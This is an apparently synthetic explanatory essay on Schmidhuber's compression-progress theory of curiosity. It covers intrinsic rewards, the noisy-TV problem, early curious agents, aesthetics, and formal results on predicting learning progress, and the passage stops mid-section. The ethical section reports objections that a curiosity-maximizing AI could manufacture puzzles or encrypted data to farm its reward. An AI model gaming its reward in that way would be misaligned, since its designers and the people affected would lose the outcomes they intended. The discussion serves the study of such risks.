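# Compression progress and curiosity as a universal value, and the noisy-TV problem

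## Curiosity as a reward and the claim that it is a universal value

Compression progress is the number of bits a learner saves on data it already holds when it finds a better way to encode them. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber built a theory of curiosity on this quantity. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), he argued that data interest an observer only while the observer is still learning to compress them, and that a drive for such progress motivates infants, mathematicians, composers and comedians, as well as suitably built machines. Some people now go further and propose curiosity as the goal of an advanced AI, because they expect a machine with that goal to do science and art, or at least to leave humans alive as objects of interest.

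### Reinforcement learning and intrinsic reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent receives an observation, such as an image of a game screen, and chooses an action. The environment then returns a new observation and a number, the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to increase the total reward over time. The agent is not given the right action and learns only from rewards, so it learns nothing about its task until its early, more or less random actions happen to earn one.

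In many tasks, an agent that acts at random almost never receives a reward. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) gives the examples of a maze with a reward only at the exit and a robot arm that must complete a long sequence of movements before it receives any reward. Suppose the maze has ten junctions with two branches each, and only one sequence of turns leads out. An agent that turns at random gets out once in 1,024 attempts on average. With twenty junctions, it gets out about once in a million. Every failure gives zero reward, so the agent learns no more from a near miss than from a wrong turn at the start.

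An intrinsic reward gives such an agent something to learn from in the meantime. The agent computes this reward from its own experience, for instance from how rarely it has visited a place. Another common choice uses the agent's world model, its learned predictor of what it will observe after each action, and pays the agent according to how wrong the last prediction was. The designer then adds the two rewards together:

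r = r_task + β·r_intrinsic

The weight β sets how much curiosity counts relative to the task. Most designers choose it by hand, and a poor choice can distract the agent so badly that it does worse than with no bonus, as *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. Even a good choice changes the problem, because the policy that maximizes r may not maximize r_task. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore allows β to shrink during training, and recommends intrinsic rewards that fall to zero on their own once the agent has learned how its environment works. *CDE* (2025) applies curiosity bonuses to language models, rewarding answers to which the model had given a low probability but capping the bonus at a fraction of the ordinary reward. All of this work uses curiosity as a means to the task, and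 the designers deliberately keep it small.

### Prediction and compression

A system that predicts data well can also store them in few bits. If it assigns an event probability p, it needs about −log2 p bits to record that event. An event with probability one half takes one bit, one with probability one quarter takes two, and a certain event takes none.

If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, an observer who believes it is fair uses one bit to encode each toss, or 100 bits for 100 tosses. An observer who knows the bias uses 0.15 bits for each head and 3.32 bits for each tail, or about 47 bits for 90 heads and 10 tails. When the first observer learns the bias, its code for the same tosses shrinks by about 53 bits, which is its compression progress. A stricter measure also counts the bits needed to record the learned rule. Recording the number of heads in 100 tosses takes less than seven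 bits, so the saving is still about 46 bits.

A code length of 0.15 bits is possible, even though a binary digit can't be split, because arithmetic coding encodes the whole sequence at once. It divides the line from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each possible sequence, and each segment's width equals its sequence's probability. A binary number that falls within a segment identifies the sequence, and wider segments need fewer digits. According to the bound in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026), the code exceeds −log2 of the sequence's probability by at most 2 bits, so the 100 tosses fit into 49 bits. The paper also does the reverse, building a next-word predictor from a compressor whose codewords keep texts in dictionary order. The predictor gives each text a probability of at least 2 to the power of minus its code length.

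Language models learn by predicting the next word or piece of a word, which is equivalent to minimizing code length, the number of bits needed to encode the text. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) therefore scores a model by the number of bits its predictions would need to encode a document, divided by the document's original size. This score leaves out the size of the model itself. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, include it because a compressor could otherwise appear to save bits by storing the data in its own rules.

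The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest computer program that prints the string and then halts. No general procedure can find that program, so any real compressor gives only an upper limit on the complexity, which can be far above the true value. Schmidhuber's example is the decimal expansion of π. A short program generates all the digits, but they look random to a learner that counts frequencies.

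### Uncertainty and the noisy television

An observer who has learned the coin's bias still cannot predict the next toss. This remaining unpredictability, which no further data would remove, is called aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the observer's ignorance, and more data can reduce it. The observer faces both kinds during the first few tosses, but after a thousand tosses nearly all the remaining uncertainty is aleatoric.

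Whether uncertainty counts as epistemic depends on the model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the complete physical state of a coin could predict its fall better than chance, so for that person part of the uncertainty would be epistemic. The classification also depends on where the data come from. Machine-learning researchers often define epistemic uncertainty as whatever more training data would remove, but Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proved that this definition conflicts with how the field measures it. In Young's construction, every training example comes from one place, where the outcomes are fair coin tosses. At a second place, the outcome always equals a hidden bit. The learner could find out the bit from a single sample at the second place, but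 a million more from the first would not help. This matters for curiosity because an exploring agent chooses where its data come from, and it may have to go somewhere else to learn what it doesn't know.

The noisy-TV problem arises when a reward fails to separate uncertainty that learning can reduce from uncertainty that it cannot. An agent rewarded for prediction error can collect reward indefinitely from a television showing static, because every frame differs from its world model's prediction and more watching does not make the next frame more predictable. Schmidhuber's 1990 agents were rewarded for prediction error and so faced this problem. In 1991 he proposed rewarding improvement in the predictions instead, which static does not provide. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) later tested the effect with a television in a simulated maze in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*.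 In developmental psychology, *Individual Differences in Infants’ Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity* makes the same point about infants, who could get stuck on the pattern of raindrops if they attended only to the most surprising events.

### Descriptive, engineering and ethical claims

People who defend compression progress may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one may not support another.

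The descriptive claim is that human curiosity is a drive for compression progress, or something close to it. Schmidhuber made the broadest version of this claim, extending it to art, music and jokes. Frédéric Kaplan and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, who work on curious robots, proposed a narrower version called the learning progress hypothesis. *The Curious U* describes it as the idea that the human brain tracks how fast its competence at a task is growing and adjusts motivation to match.

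The engineering claim is that rewarding such progress makes a learning agent better at what its designers want. Schmidhuber argued that a sufficiently general learner would discover the usefulness of curiosity by itself, but that building the drive in from the start could save a great deal of time where computation is limited and rewards are rare. He openly set aside the possibility that curiosity might do harm. He still holds to the program. *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987* (Schmidhuber, 2026) lists artificial curiosity among the lines of work that lead toward machines that improve their own learning algorithms.

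The ethical claim is that compression progress is good in itself, or is the right goal for a superintelligence. According to *Unforeseen maximum*, a critical article on the AI Alignment Forum, Schmidhuber told the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, that increasing the compression of sensory data was the best and most moral utility function an AI could have. Fortune (2023) reported that Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, had argued that a "maximally curious" AI would probably be the safest kind, on the theory that a superintelligence would find humanity more interesting than its absence. In February 2026 he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that the best goal he could think of for AI was understanding the universe, which he takes to require spreading intelligence and consciousness, though he spoke only of probabilities.

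Musk recommends curiosity for the results he expects from it, mainly human survival, so his case depends on whether he has correctly predicted how a curious machine would behave. Someone who holds that compression progress is good in itself doesn't need such a prediction, but must accept whatever results from pursuing it.

In the formula above, a machine whose only purpose is curiosity has no r_task. Burda and colleagues trained agents this way in 54 simulated environments, most of them Atari games. The agents had no access to the game score, which the researchers used only to evaluate them afterwards. One version still outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games, though curious agents did worse than random in a few. The researchers suggest that game designers are good at laying out a path for a curious player to follow. If they are right, much of the agents' success is due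 to the designers, and curiosity alone should accomplish less in a world that nobody designed to reward it.

### The reach of the evidence

Studies of people can test the descriptive claim. *To know or not to know?*, a review of curiosity research, cites experiments in which infants looked longer at sequences from which they were learning fastest, and in which adults chose among online games in a way that maximized their learning progress. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* sets the learning progress account beside a competing, older theory, the "information gap" theory, in which curiosity starts when a person notices a gap between what they know and what they want to know. The learning progress hypothesis is also imprecise, and *The Curious U* finds several distinct mechanisms for it but no agreed one. An experiment can therefore support learning progress in general without showing that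 the brain counts the bits saved by compression. Even a perfect description of human curiosity would not show that curiosity is good.

The engineering claim can be examined through experiments with learning agents, which show only the policy that training happened to find, or through mathematical proof, which can cover the best possible policy under a given reward. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) imagine a machine whose alarm either rings once, at a time the agent cannot predict, or never rings. At the start, the agent must choose one of two permanent modes. Inspection tells it immediately whether the alarm will ever ring, then leaves the machine's display dark. Play keeps the display running with random digits and colors, whose probabilities the agent already knows. The agent can hear the alarm in either mode, so if it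 inspects, it loses only random output that it could imitate with dice. Yet if the reward is the improbability of each observation, and later rewards count for less, every policy with the highest expected reward chooses play. The agent ends up with the noisy television even though it has made no error in learning or planning.

Measurements of how well language models compress text concern the link between prediction and ability, so they bear mainly on the engineering claim. Systems in which a language model judges what is worth learning next also bear mainly on that claim, but they raise the further question of whether one standard of interest could serve every mind. Herrmann and Schmidhuber think that general intelligences might converge on such a standard, but they see no reason to assume that present language models already have it.

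Thought experiments can test the ethical claim when it is stated as an instruction to maximize something. At the 2009 summit, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that a machine could gain more compression from artificial puzzles made for the purpose than from science or art. If he is right, one such case is enough to refute Schmidhuber's view of where the maximum lies, but it does not show how likely a real system is to seek out such puzzles. Musk's and Schmidhuber's forecasts of how curious superintelligences will treat humans are only as strong as the reasons given for them, since no such machine exists to check them against. Measurement cannot settle whether compression progress is good in itself. That requires ethical argument, for example about whether a universe full of discoveries would be worth anything if nobody in it enjoyed them.

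## The theory of compression progress

Schmidhuber's theory rests on two quantities, which he calls beauty and interestingness. Both depend on the observer as well as on the data. In *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, published in 2010, he wrote O(t) for the state of an observer O at time t, which covers what O has learned so far and the method O uses to compress. The beauty of some data D for that observer is the negative of its code length:

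B(D, O(t)) = −(bits that O needs at time t to encode D)

If an observer needs 300 bits to encode one melody and 200 to encode another, their beauties are −300 and −200, so the second is more beautiful. The 2008 text omits the minus sign, and its formula taken literally would make static more beautiful than any melody. Schmidhuber compares only things the observer regards as comparable, such as two faces or two proofs of a theorem. Otherwise a blank sheet would count as more beautiful than every painting. An observer who has seen many faces can store one typical face and record only how each new face differs from it, so faces close to the typical one need few bits. He suggests this is why many people prefer faces like their own, which they see in the mirror every day.

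Interestingness is the rate at which beauty increases, ∂B/∂t. Schmidhuber's overview page, *Formal Theory of Creativity & Fun & Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)*, gives the version for time that runs in steps:

I(D, O(t)) = B(D, O(t)) − B(D, O(t−1))

If the observer finds a way to shorten the 300-bit melody to 200 bits, its interestingness during that step is 100 bits. When the observer can shorten it no further, its interestingness drops to zero, and the melody is boring even though it is as beautiful as it will ever be to that observer. A dark room is boring because its code is already short, and white noise because its code never gets shorter. In *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007), Schmidhuber summed up the advice to a curious agent as maximizing the first derivative of subjective beauty.

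These definitions are narrower than the words' ordinary meanings. Schmidhuber excludes the pleasure of a hot bath on a cold day and the appeal of a song that reminds someone of a first kiss, because neither comes from learning.

### The four components

An agent built on the theory needs a stored history, a compressor that improves, a measure of the improvement, and a reward optimizer that chooses actions.

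The history contains everything the agent has observed and done, including its rewards. Schmidhuber calls these data "holy" because they are the agent's only basis for knowing about the world. He argues that a brain could hold such a record. A human life lasts about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, and a brain has about 10¹⁰ neurons with 10⁴ synapses each. If each synapse stores 6 bits and half of that capacity goes to raw data, there is room for about 10⁵ bits per second of life, roughly the data rate of a film. This estimate concerns only capacity and is not evidence that brains keep such a record.

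The compressor searches the history for regularities, and any predictor can serve as one. The code length includes the compressor's own size, as in the stricter measure for the biased coin. If an agent models its surroundings as a 3-D simulation, the code length includes the bits that describe every polygon and surface texture, plus the bits that record every difference between the simulation and what the agent sees. Adding a polygon counts as progress only if it removes more bits of difference than it takes to describe.

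The measure of improvement compares the compressor before and after learning, and converts the number of bits saved into a reward. The reward optimizer is a reinforcement learning algorithm that chooses actions to maximize this reward. It can learn to seek out things the agent has never seen. In Schmidhuber's example, every red box in an environment holds a new geometric pattern that is easy to learn, and every blue box holds a white noise generator. After opening a few of each, the agent has earned rewards only from red boxes, so the optimizer only has to learn to open the next unopened red box.

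Optimization is harder in most environments because the reward for a pattern disappears once the agent has learned it, and a good optimizer must predict this decline. Standard algorithms are not guaranteed to do so. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's design for an agent that weighs all computable environments, is a theoretical optimum, but it would need unlimited computation time. Herrmann and Schmidhuber later studied to what extent any learner can predict where it will make progress.

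### Scoring both compressors on the same history

Let h be the history up to and including the newest observation, p(t) the compressor before it learns from that observation, and p(t+1) the compressor afterwards. C(p, h) is the number of bits needed to specify the compressor p and to encode h with it. The intrinsic reward is

r_int(t+1) = C(p(t), h) − C(p(t+1), h)

Schmidhuber insists in every version of the theory that both terms use the same h, which means any difference between them must come from the compressor. An agent might watch static for an hour and then sit in the dark for an hour. Comparing the code length of the static under the old compressor with that of the darkness under the new one would show an enormous saving, although the agent had learned nothing. Comparing the whole history before an observation with the longer history after it leads to the opposite error, because the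 longer history will usually have a greater code length even if the agent has just learned something useful.

The drawback is that each evaluation has to go through everything the agent has ever observed, so the computation required grows in proportion to the agent's age. Schmidhuber therefore let the compressor run at its own pace, partly during "sleep", and issue rewards when it finished. The optimizer must then determine which of many earlier actions led to each reward. Scoring only recent data takes less computation, but then a compressor can get worse on older data without any penalty.

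A further variant charges for running time. If τ(p, h) is the time that p takes to reproduce the history, the cost becomes

C_time(p, h) = C(p, h) + log₂ τ(p, h)

Halving the running time counts as much as saving one bit. A compressor that saves 10 bits but takes 1,024 times as long makes no progress, and an agent that learns to do an old calculation in half the time makes one bit of progress. Gains in speed therefore count for only a little. Making a calculation a million times faster counts as about 20 bits, while finding one regularity in a long history can save thousands.

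### An example with three streams

Suppose an observer has three streams of 1,000 bits each. The first is all zeros. The second is white noise, generated by tossing a fair coin. The third is a block of 100 coin tosses repeated ten times. The observer already knows about constant streams, so it encodes the zeros in 10 bits, enough to record how many there are. It sees no regularity in the other two streams, so it stores them bit by bit.

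The observer reads each stream three times. After the first reading of the patterned stream, it finds that the second half copies the first half. If recording such a rule takes 20 bits, the stream now compresses to 500 + 20 = 520 bits, and the reward is 480. After the second reading, the observer finds that the repeating block is only 100 bits long. The code shrinks to 120 bits, and the reward is a further 400. The third reading does not shorten the code, so it brings no reward.

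For comparison, suppose an agent earns one point for every bit it guesses wrong. It carries rules over from one reading to the next but does not memorize individual bits, so rereading the noise is like watching fresh noise. On the patterned stream, it guesses blindly at first and gets about 500 bits wrong. Once it knows that the halves match, it gets about 250 wrong, all in the first half. Once it knows the length of the block, it gets about 50 wrong, all in the first 100 bits.

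| Stream | Code length at the start and after each reading | Reward for compression progress | Reward for prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| White noise | 1,000, 1,000, 1,000, 1,000 | 0, 0, 0 | 500, 500, 500 |
| Hidden pattern | 1,000, 520, 120, 120 | 480, 400, 0 | 500, 250, 50 |

The prediction-error agent earns 1,500 points from the noise and 800 from the pattern, and the gap widens with every further reading. On the first reading, both streams yield 500 points, so the error alone does not indicate which one contains something to learn. The compression-progress agent earns 880 bits from the pattern and nothing from the other streams.

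These results depend on the observer. Someone who had never seen a constant stream would gain 990 bits from the zeros, but only once. An observer whose learning method cannot detect repetition would gain as little from the hidden pattern as from noise.

### Why the total is finite

On fixed data, the rewards add up to a simple total. If the code length starts at L₀ and then goes through L₁, L₂ and so on to Lₙ, the sum of the rewards is

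(L₀ − L₁) + (L₁ − L₂) + … + (Lₙ₋₁ − Lₙ) = L₀ − Lₙ

Every length between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. In the example, 480 + 400 = 1,000 − 120. A code length cannot fall below zero, so the agent can never get more than L₀ bits of reward in total from the data. It also gains nothing by forgetting. If its code for the patterned stream goes back up from 120 to 520 bits, it loses 400 bits of reward, and relearning the rule only returns the same 400. This protection disappears if the designer rewards improvements but does not penalize losses.

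When new observations keep arriving, the same cancellation leaves a total reward equal to the number of bits needed to encode each observation on arrival, summed over all observations, minus the number needed to encode the whole history at the end, apart from the size of the initial compressor. Zeros take few bits at both times and noise takes many at both times, so neither yields much reward. The agent is rewarded only for data that take many bits to encode on arrival and fewer later. More repetitions of the same 100-bit block would not help, because the agent can already predict them. To keep receiving reward, it needs data with regularities that it has not yet learned.

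Schmidhuber accepts that the reward eventually vanishes in an environment with nothing new to learn. He regards this as an advantage over a bonus of fixed weight, because the agent then acts on lasting needs such as daily food. However, an agent with no other purpose can keep earning reward only by finding or making new data. The formula does not restrict where these data come from, which is the basis for the objection that an agent could feed itself encrypted data.

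An agent can make progress by thinking harder about old data or by collecting new data. *Coherence Progress*, by Schaul, Pape and colleagues, separates the two. It defines the coherence of a history as the average number of bits saved by compressing two parts of it together instead of separately. A new observation is interesting if it raises this number, even if the compressor never changes. They tested the measure on Wikipedia articles about animals, using a program that started with the article on humans and always added the one that raised coherence most. It picked chimpanzee, hippopotamus, jaguar and leopard, in that order, and never picked an empty article, a randomly scrambled one or a repetition.

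Schaul and colleagues also point out that an ideal compressor, which always finds the shortest program for its data, cannot make learning progress. Curiosity in Schmidhuber's sense therefore requires a limited mind. This matters for the claim that compression progress is the proper goal of any superintelligence, because the better such a mind already compresses its observations, the less reward it can expect from thinking about them further.

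### The systems of the 1990s

Schmidhuber built curious agents long before he wrote down the full measure, which rescores the entire history, and none of his early designs computes it. In *Developmental Robotics, Optimal Artificial Curiosity, Creativity, Music, and the Fine Arts*, Schmidhuber (2006) acknowledged that he knew of no experiment that had used such a measure. The early results therefore support approximations of the theory.

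The 1990 system used a recurrent neural network, a type of network with a memory of earlier inputs, to predict the agent's next inputs and rewards. A separate network, the controller, chose the actions and received a curiosity reward proportional to the predictor's error on the latest observation. Schmidhuber assumed that a predictor with a large error would go on to improve. As it did, the reward would shrink and the controller would turn to something else, which he described as boredom. In the formula's terms, this reward includes the old model's error but leaves out the new model's. The omission causes problems when errors don't lead to learning, either because the agent faces static or because its predictor is too weak to learn a real regularity.

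Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, restored the missing comparison in approximate form. He added a network that learned to predict the world model's error in each situation, and he based the agent's reward on changes in this prediction, so that the agent earns a reward when the expected error falls. Static makes the prediction fluctuate slightly, but these changes cancel out over time. Reiner Wahnsiedler ran the experiments in a two-dimensional world with 100 states that reacted to the agent partly at random and partly according to fixed rules. The curious agent's error on the rule-governed reactions fell up to ten times faster than that of an agent exploring at random, because it soon concentrated on the states where it could still improve. This is a modest achievement, since the world was small and random exploration is inefficient.

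Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1995), in *Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments*, studied worlds whose probabilities the agent has to learn. Their agent counted how often each action in each state led to each next state, and used the frequencies as its estimates. The reward was the amount by which a new observation changed the estimates. They tried three measures of this change: the sum of the absolute changes in probability, the change in entropy (the average unpredictability of the outcome), and the relative entropy between the new and the old distribution. Relative entropy is the average number of extra bits needed to encode events with the old probabilities when the new ones are correct.

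Their smaller world had ten states and ten actions. Nine states followed fixed rules. In the tenth, every action led to each of the ten states with equal probability. The curious agent learned to go to this random state as fast as it could, and for a while that was the right choice, because there was little left to learn in the other states. Its reward there shrank over time, whereas a prediction-error agent would have kept earning the same amount. With ten equally likely outcomes, the tenth try of an action changes the estimated probabilities by about 0.18 in total, and the thousandth by about 0.0018. The reward never quite reaches zero, since more tries always improve the estimates, but it soon becomes too small to compete with any other reward.

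The curious agent, which was rewarded for changes in entropy, at first learned more slowly than random exploration. Storck and colleagues measured the distance between the estimated and true probabilities, which started at 204.93. After 1,024 experiments, random exploration had reduced it to 2.97 and the curious agent to 67.73. The curious agent took the lead only after more than 8,000 experiments. At the end, after 262,144 experiments, its distance was 0.35, compared with 1.07 for random exploration. The curious agent's advantage was much larger in a world with 100 states and 100 actions. It needed 26 million steps to bring the entropy of its estimates to 459, just below the true value of 460.5, while random exploration needed 1.6 billion.

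All these agents learned from statistics, so they could not discover that a short program generates the digits of π. In 1997, Schmidhuber therefore replaced the predictor and the controller with two competing modules, the "left brain" and the "right brain", which wrote programs in a general programming language. Either module could propose running a program as an experiment and bet on the result. The other could decline or bet on a different result. The system then ran the program and transferred the stake from the loser to the winner. *Learning One Abstract Bit at a Time* (2022) gives the example of a bet on whether storage cell 15 will contain the value 5 after a certain program has run until it triggers a special interrupt. The winner gets +1 and the loser −1.

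The bets let the system bet on one abstract fact and ignore everything else, whereas the 1990 predictor had to account for every pixel. Once both modules predicted the same outcome for an experiment, neither could win more by betting on it, so they had to look for new experiments. Neither module could expect to win in the long run by betting on a fair coin. Novelty here meant whatever the opposing module could not yet predict, rather than the number of bits saved in compressing a history.

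Schmidhuber reports that curiosity sped up the collection of external reward in experiments with the systems built from 1991 on. This is evidence for the engineering claim, but the effect depends on the environment. Storck and colleagues mention two sets of experiments by Storck in which exploration helped the agent collect reward in one environment and slowed it down in another. They add that one can always design an environment in which curiosity does harm.

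### Art, music, jokes and science

Schmidhuber's example from art is his own drawing of a butterfly and a vase with a flower. Every line in it is part of a circle, and one rule generates all the circles. Schmidhuber starts with a circular frame and draws a second circle of the same size, centered on the frame's leftmost point. Each point where two equal circles touch or cross then becomes the center of two new circles, one the same size and one half as large. A short program can therefore encode the whole picture. Most viewers soon notice that the curves fit together, though few can state the rule. According to the theory, their pleasure comes from the drop in code length as they begin to see the regularity. The artist gets the same kind of reward for finding it, which took Schmidhuber many failed attempts.

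A listener who wants the next song to be interesting should avoid one he has just heard ten times, because he can predict it, and one with a completely unfamiliar rhythm and tonality, because he cannot find its pattern. Schmidhuber uses Arnold Schönberg's twelve-tone music to show how much the appeal of music depends on the listener. It is less popular than pop music, presumably because its structure is harder to detect, but people who have studied its principles tend to appreciate it more.

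Schmidhuber's example of a joke is the sentence "Biological organisms are driven by the 'Four Big F's': Feeding, Fighting, Fleeing, Mating." The reader expects another word with F, so "Mating" is a surprise and takes extra bits to store. The reader then quickly connects it with the F-word that the sentence avoids. Because the ending now fits what the reader already knew, it can be stored in fewer bits, and the theory equates the fun with the bits saved. Schmidhuber compares this to the pleasure of acquiring a skill. When he learned to juggle three balls as an adult, he noticed in the mirror that he grinned whenever he made progress.

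Schmidhuber's example from science is gravity. Newton's law can be written in a few symbols, yet it shortens the description of every recorded fall of an apple and of many other movements. Einstein's general relativity then accounted for many deviations from Newton's predictions that physicists had had to record as exceptions. Schmidhuber reserves the word "discovery" for an unusually large improvement in compression. He thinks science differs from art mainly in that a scientist writes down the new regularity, while a viewer of a painting may feel that something has become simpler without being able to say what.

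The theory differs here from an older tradition in aesthetics. From the 1930s on, writers such as George Birkhoff and, later, Max Bense tried to explain the appeal of an artwork by its ratio of order to complexity, or of expected to unexpected information, and some looked for an ideal value. Schmidhuber rejects any such value because it would depend only on the object. A song has the same notes at the twentieth hearing as at the first, so a ratio calculated from the notes cannot explain why the listener has tired of it. Schaul and colleagues give the example of a mathematics textbook, which looks random to most children, can fascinate a reader with the right background, and is of no interest to someone who already knows its contents. They also warn against assuming that people simply move on to more complex things as they learn, because what interests them next depends on exactly what they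 have learned.

### Predictions that could fail

The theory's most direct prediction is that people enjoy a pattern most when their predictions of it are improving fastest, and stop enjoying it when their predictions become perfect or stop improving. Schmidhuber proposed an experiment in which people try to anticipate sequences of events that contain patterns of varying difficulty, and rate their enjoyment as they go. Psychologists have since tested versions of this idea on adults and infants.

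The account of music makes a similar prediction. If listeners with and without training hear the same twelve-tone piece repeatedly, the trained ones should enjoy it more at first and lose interest once they have absorbed its structure. If enjoyment depended on a fixed ratio of order to surprise, the groups would not differ and their enjoyment would not change over time. The experimenter has to measure what the listeners learn separately from what they like, for instance by asking them to predict the next notes. Otherwise a defender of the theory could explain any preference after the fact by supposing that the favored piece contained a pattern the listener could learn.

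Schmidhuber's evidence on the butterfly drawing doesn't clearly separate beauty from interest. He observes that people who understand the drawing's construction tend to appreciate it more. This fits his definition of beauty, since the drawing has a shorter code for them. But under his theory, their interest should be gone once they fully understand the construction. An experiment would have to measure separately how beautiful viewers find the drawing and how much they want to keep looking at it.

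The account of humor predicts that a surprising ending without a pattern isn't funny. If the list ended with "Tuesday", the surprise would be at least as great, but the joke would fail. That counts against explanations based on surprise alone, but any theory in which a punch line has to make sense predicts the same. The theory has more trouble explaining why people laugh at the joke, which saves a few bits, but not at Newton's law, which saves vastly more. Speed may explain part of this, since interestingness is a rate and the reader gets the joke in a second. Schmidhuber doesn't offer a calculation, and nobody can make one without knowing how a human brain encodes sentences.

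To check whether a scientific law shortens the record of observations, researchers can encode the same observations with and without it. This does not show whether the saving motivates physicists. Schmidhuber writes that physicists follow the drive for compression progress when they are not occupied with external reward. But if a physicist spends years on a problem without making progress, a defender of the theory can always point to salary or reputation, or say that the physicist expected progress that never came. To test the claim, researchers would have to record in advance how much progress scientists expect from various problems, then see whether they choose accordingly when pay and prestige are equal.

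## Formal results on whether future learning can be predicted

An agent gets its reward for compression progress only after learning something, but it has to decide beforehand what to study. If it reads two books to find out which teaches it more, it has already done the reading that a good choice would have saved. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore use "interestingness" for the compression progress an observer can expect from further effort, whereas Schmidhuber's earlier definition covers the progress the observer has just made.

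The agent could train a second model to predict the agent's progress. Herrmann and Schmidhuber consider this difficult because the right answers change as the agent learns, each training example requires a whole round of learning, and an agent that learns from many items at once can't easily tell which of them helped. They instead ask how much the agent can infer from its past progress on the same data.

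### Description length and running time

They start with K^r(x), the length of the shortest program that prints the string x within r steps. The first million decimal digits of π take up about 3.3 million bits. When r is small, the shortest program that finishes in time contains all these digits and copies them out. Once r is large enough, a program of perhaps a few thousand bits can compute the digits instead, and K^r(x) falls by more than 3 million bits.

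K^r(x) never rises as r grows, because a program that finishes within r steps also finishes within any larger limit. Plotted against r, it forms a staircase that descends from about the length of x to its Kolmogorov complexity. Herrmann and Schmidhuber call each step down a "drop" and treat it as a breakthrough that becomes possible with that much computation. The curve describes the shortest programs that exist for each limit, which a real learner may never find. Herrmann and Schmidhuber assume, but don't prove, that a good learner stays close to the curve.

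The string x consists of everything the observer already knows, in compressed form, followed by the new object. The object may be noise, which adds bits that nothing will remove, it may contain a regularity of its own, or it may shorten the description of older data, as a bilingual inscription can make a whole archive readable. The question is whether an observer who has seen the curve up to some running time can predict further drops.

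### The time since the last drop

To get an answer that doesn't depend on the type of computer, Herrmann and Schmidhuber measure running time with the Busy Beaver function. BB(i) is the largest number of steps that any program of i bits can run before it halts. Suppose the last drop came at running time BB(m), the observer has followed the curve up to BB(t), and the shortest description so far has k bits. They call t − m the stagnation length. Their main result is

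expected further progress ≈ 2^−(t − m)

Each additional bit of stagnation halves the progress the observer can expect, so expected progress falls by a factor of about 1,000 after 10 bits and about a million after 20.

The proof counts strings, using an earlier theorem of Nikolay Vereshchagin and Alexander Shen that about 2^(k − m) strings share a curve that ends at k bits with its last drop at m. These strings have the same kind of structure and differ in their remaining k − m random bits. So about 2^(k − m) strings fit the observed curve and have no further drop, while only about 2^(k − t) fit it and have a drop at t or later. Dividing the second number by the first gives 2^−(t − m). The count is accurate only up to a factor that can grow as a power of the string's length. For a string of a million bits, the length alone is a factor of about 2^20, so the stagnation has to be well over 20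 bits before the exponential decline is sure to outweigh this inaccuracy.

The observer also needs a prior to turn counts into expectations. A prior assigns a probability to every string before the observer sees any data. The length prior depends only on a string's length. The algorithmic prior favors strings that short programs can print, and the speed prior favors strings that short, fast programs can print. The results below hold when k − t, the maximum amount the description could still shrink, is large.

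| Prior | Chance of a further drop | Average further saving if there is one |
|---|---|---|
| Length | about 2^−(t − m) | 2 bits |
| Algorithmic | about k − t − 1 times the chance under the length prior | (k − t)/2 bits |
| Speed | almost zero | about (k − t)/2 bits |

Multiplying the two advantages of the algorithmic prior gives the ratio of expected progress:

progress under algorithmic prior / progress under length prior ≈ ¼ (k − t − 1)(k − t)

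If the description could still shrink by 100 bits, a drop is 99 times as likely under the algorithmic prior as under the length prior and saves 25 times as much, so the expected progress is 2,475 times as great. The priors differ this much because large savings are rare. For every string whose description can shrink by 11 bits, there are about two whose description can shrink by only 10. The length prior gives these strings equal weight, so small savings dominate. The algorithmic prior gives twice the weight to a string with a description one bit shorter, which cancels the difference in numbers. Expected progress still falls exponentially with stagnation under both priors. The quadratic ratio is less secure than this exponential decline, because its derivation assumes that the imprecise factor in the count is the same for both priors, and such a factor could be at least as large as the ratio.

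The theorems imply that the size and number of earlier drops hardly matter. An agent should prefer a task where it just made a small advance to one where it made a huge advance long ago. Many existing systems instead choose the task with the largest recent improvement.

The unit of time makes this advice hard to apply. BB grows faster than any computable function, so a few more bits can turn a running time of seconds into one longer than the age of the universe. The decline is therefore extremely slow when measured in ordinary steps, and the theorem gives no rate per hour of work. This growth also explains the result for the speed prior. A program that needs BB(t) steps has almost no weight compared with one that needs BB(m), so an observer with this prior regards the present description as final. Herrmann and Schmidhuber acknowledge that this is partly an artifact of such enormous running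 times.

### Tests on small programs

To study realistic running times, Herrmann and Schmidhuber ran every program up to a certain length in three simple systems, each with a limit of 100,000 steps. They could then plot the actual curve for outputs that several programs produced with different running times.

The first system tested was a 2-tag system, which reads the first letter of a word, deletes the first two letters, appends a string that depends on the letter it read, and repeats. The tests started from the word "aaa" and covered about 120 million sets of rules, each with a combined length of up to 13 letters. The second system was Rule 110, which updates each cell in a row to 0 or 1 based on its current state and those of its two neighbors. The tests used a ring of 512 cells and about 34 million starting patterns of up to 25 cells, and each run stopped when a pattern recurred. The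 third system was Brainfuck, a programming language with eight instructions. The tests left out the instruction for reading input and covered about 2.3 billion programs of up to 11 instructions.

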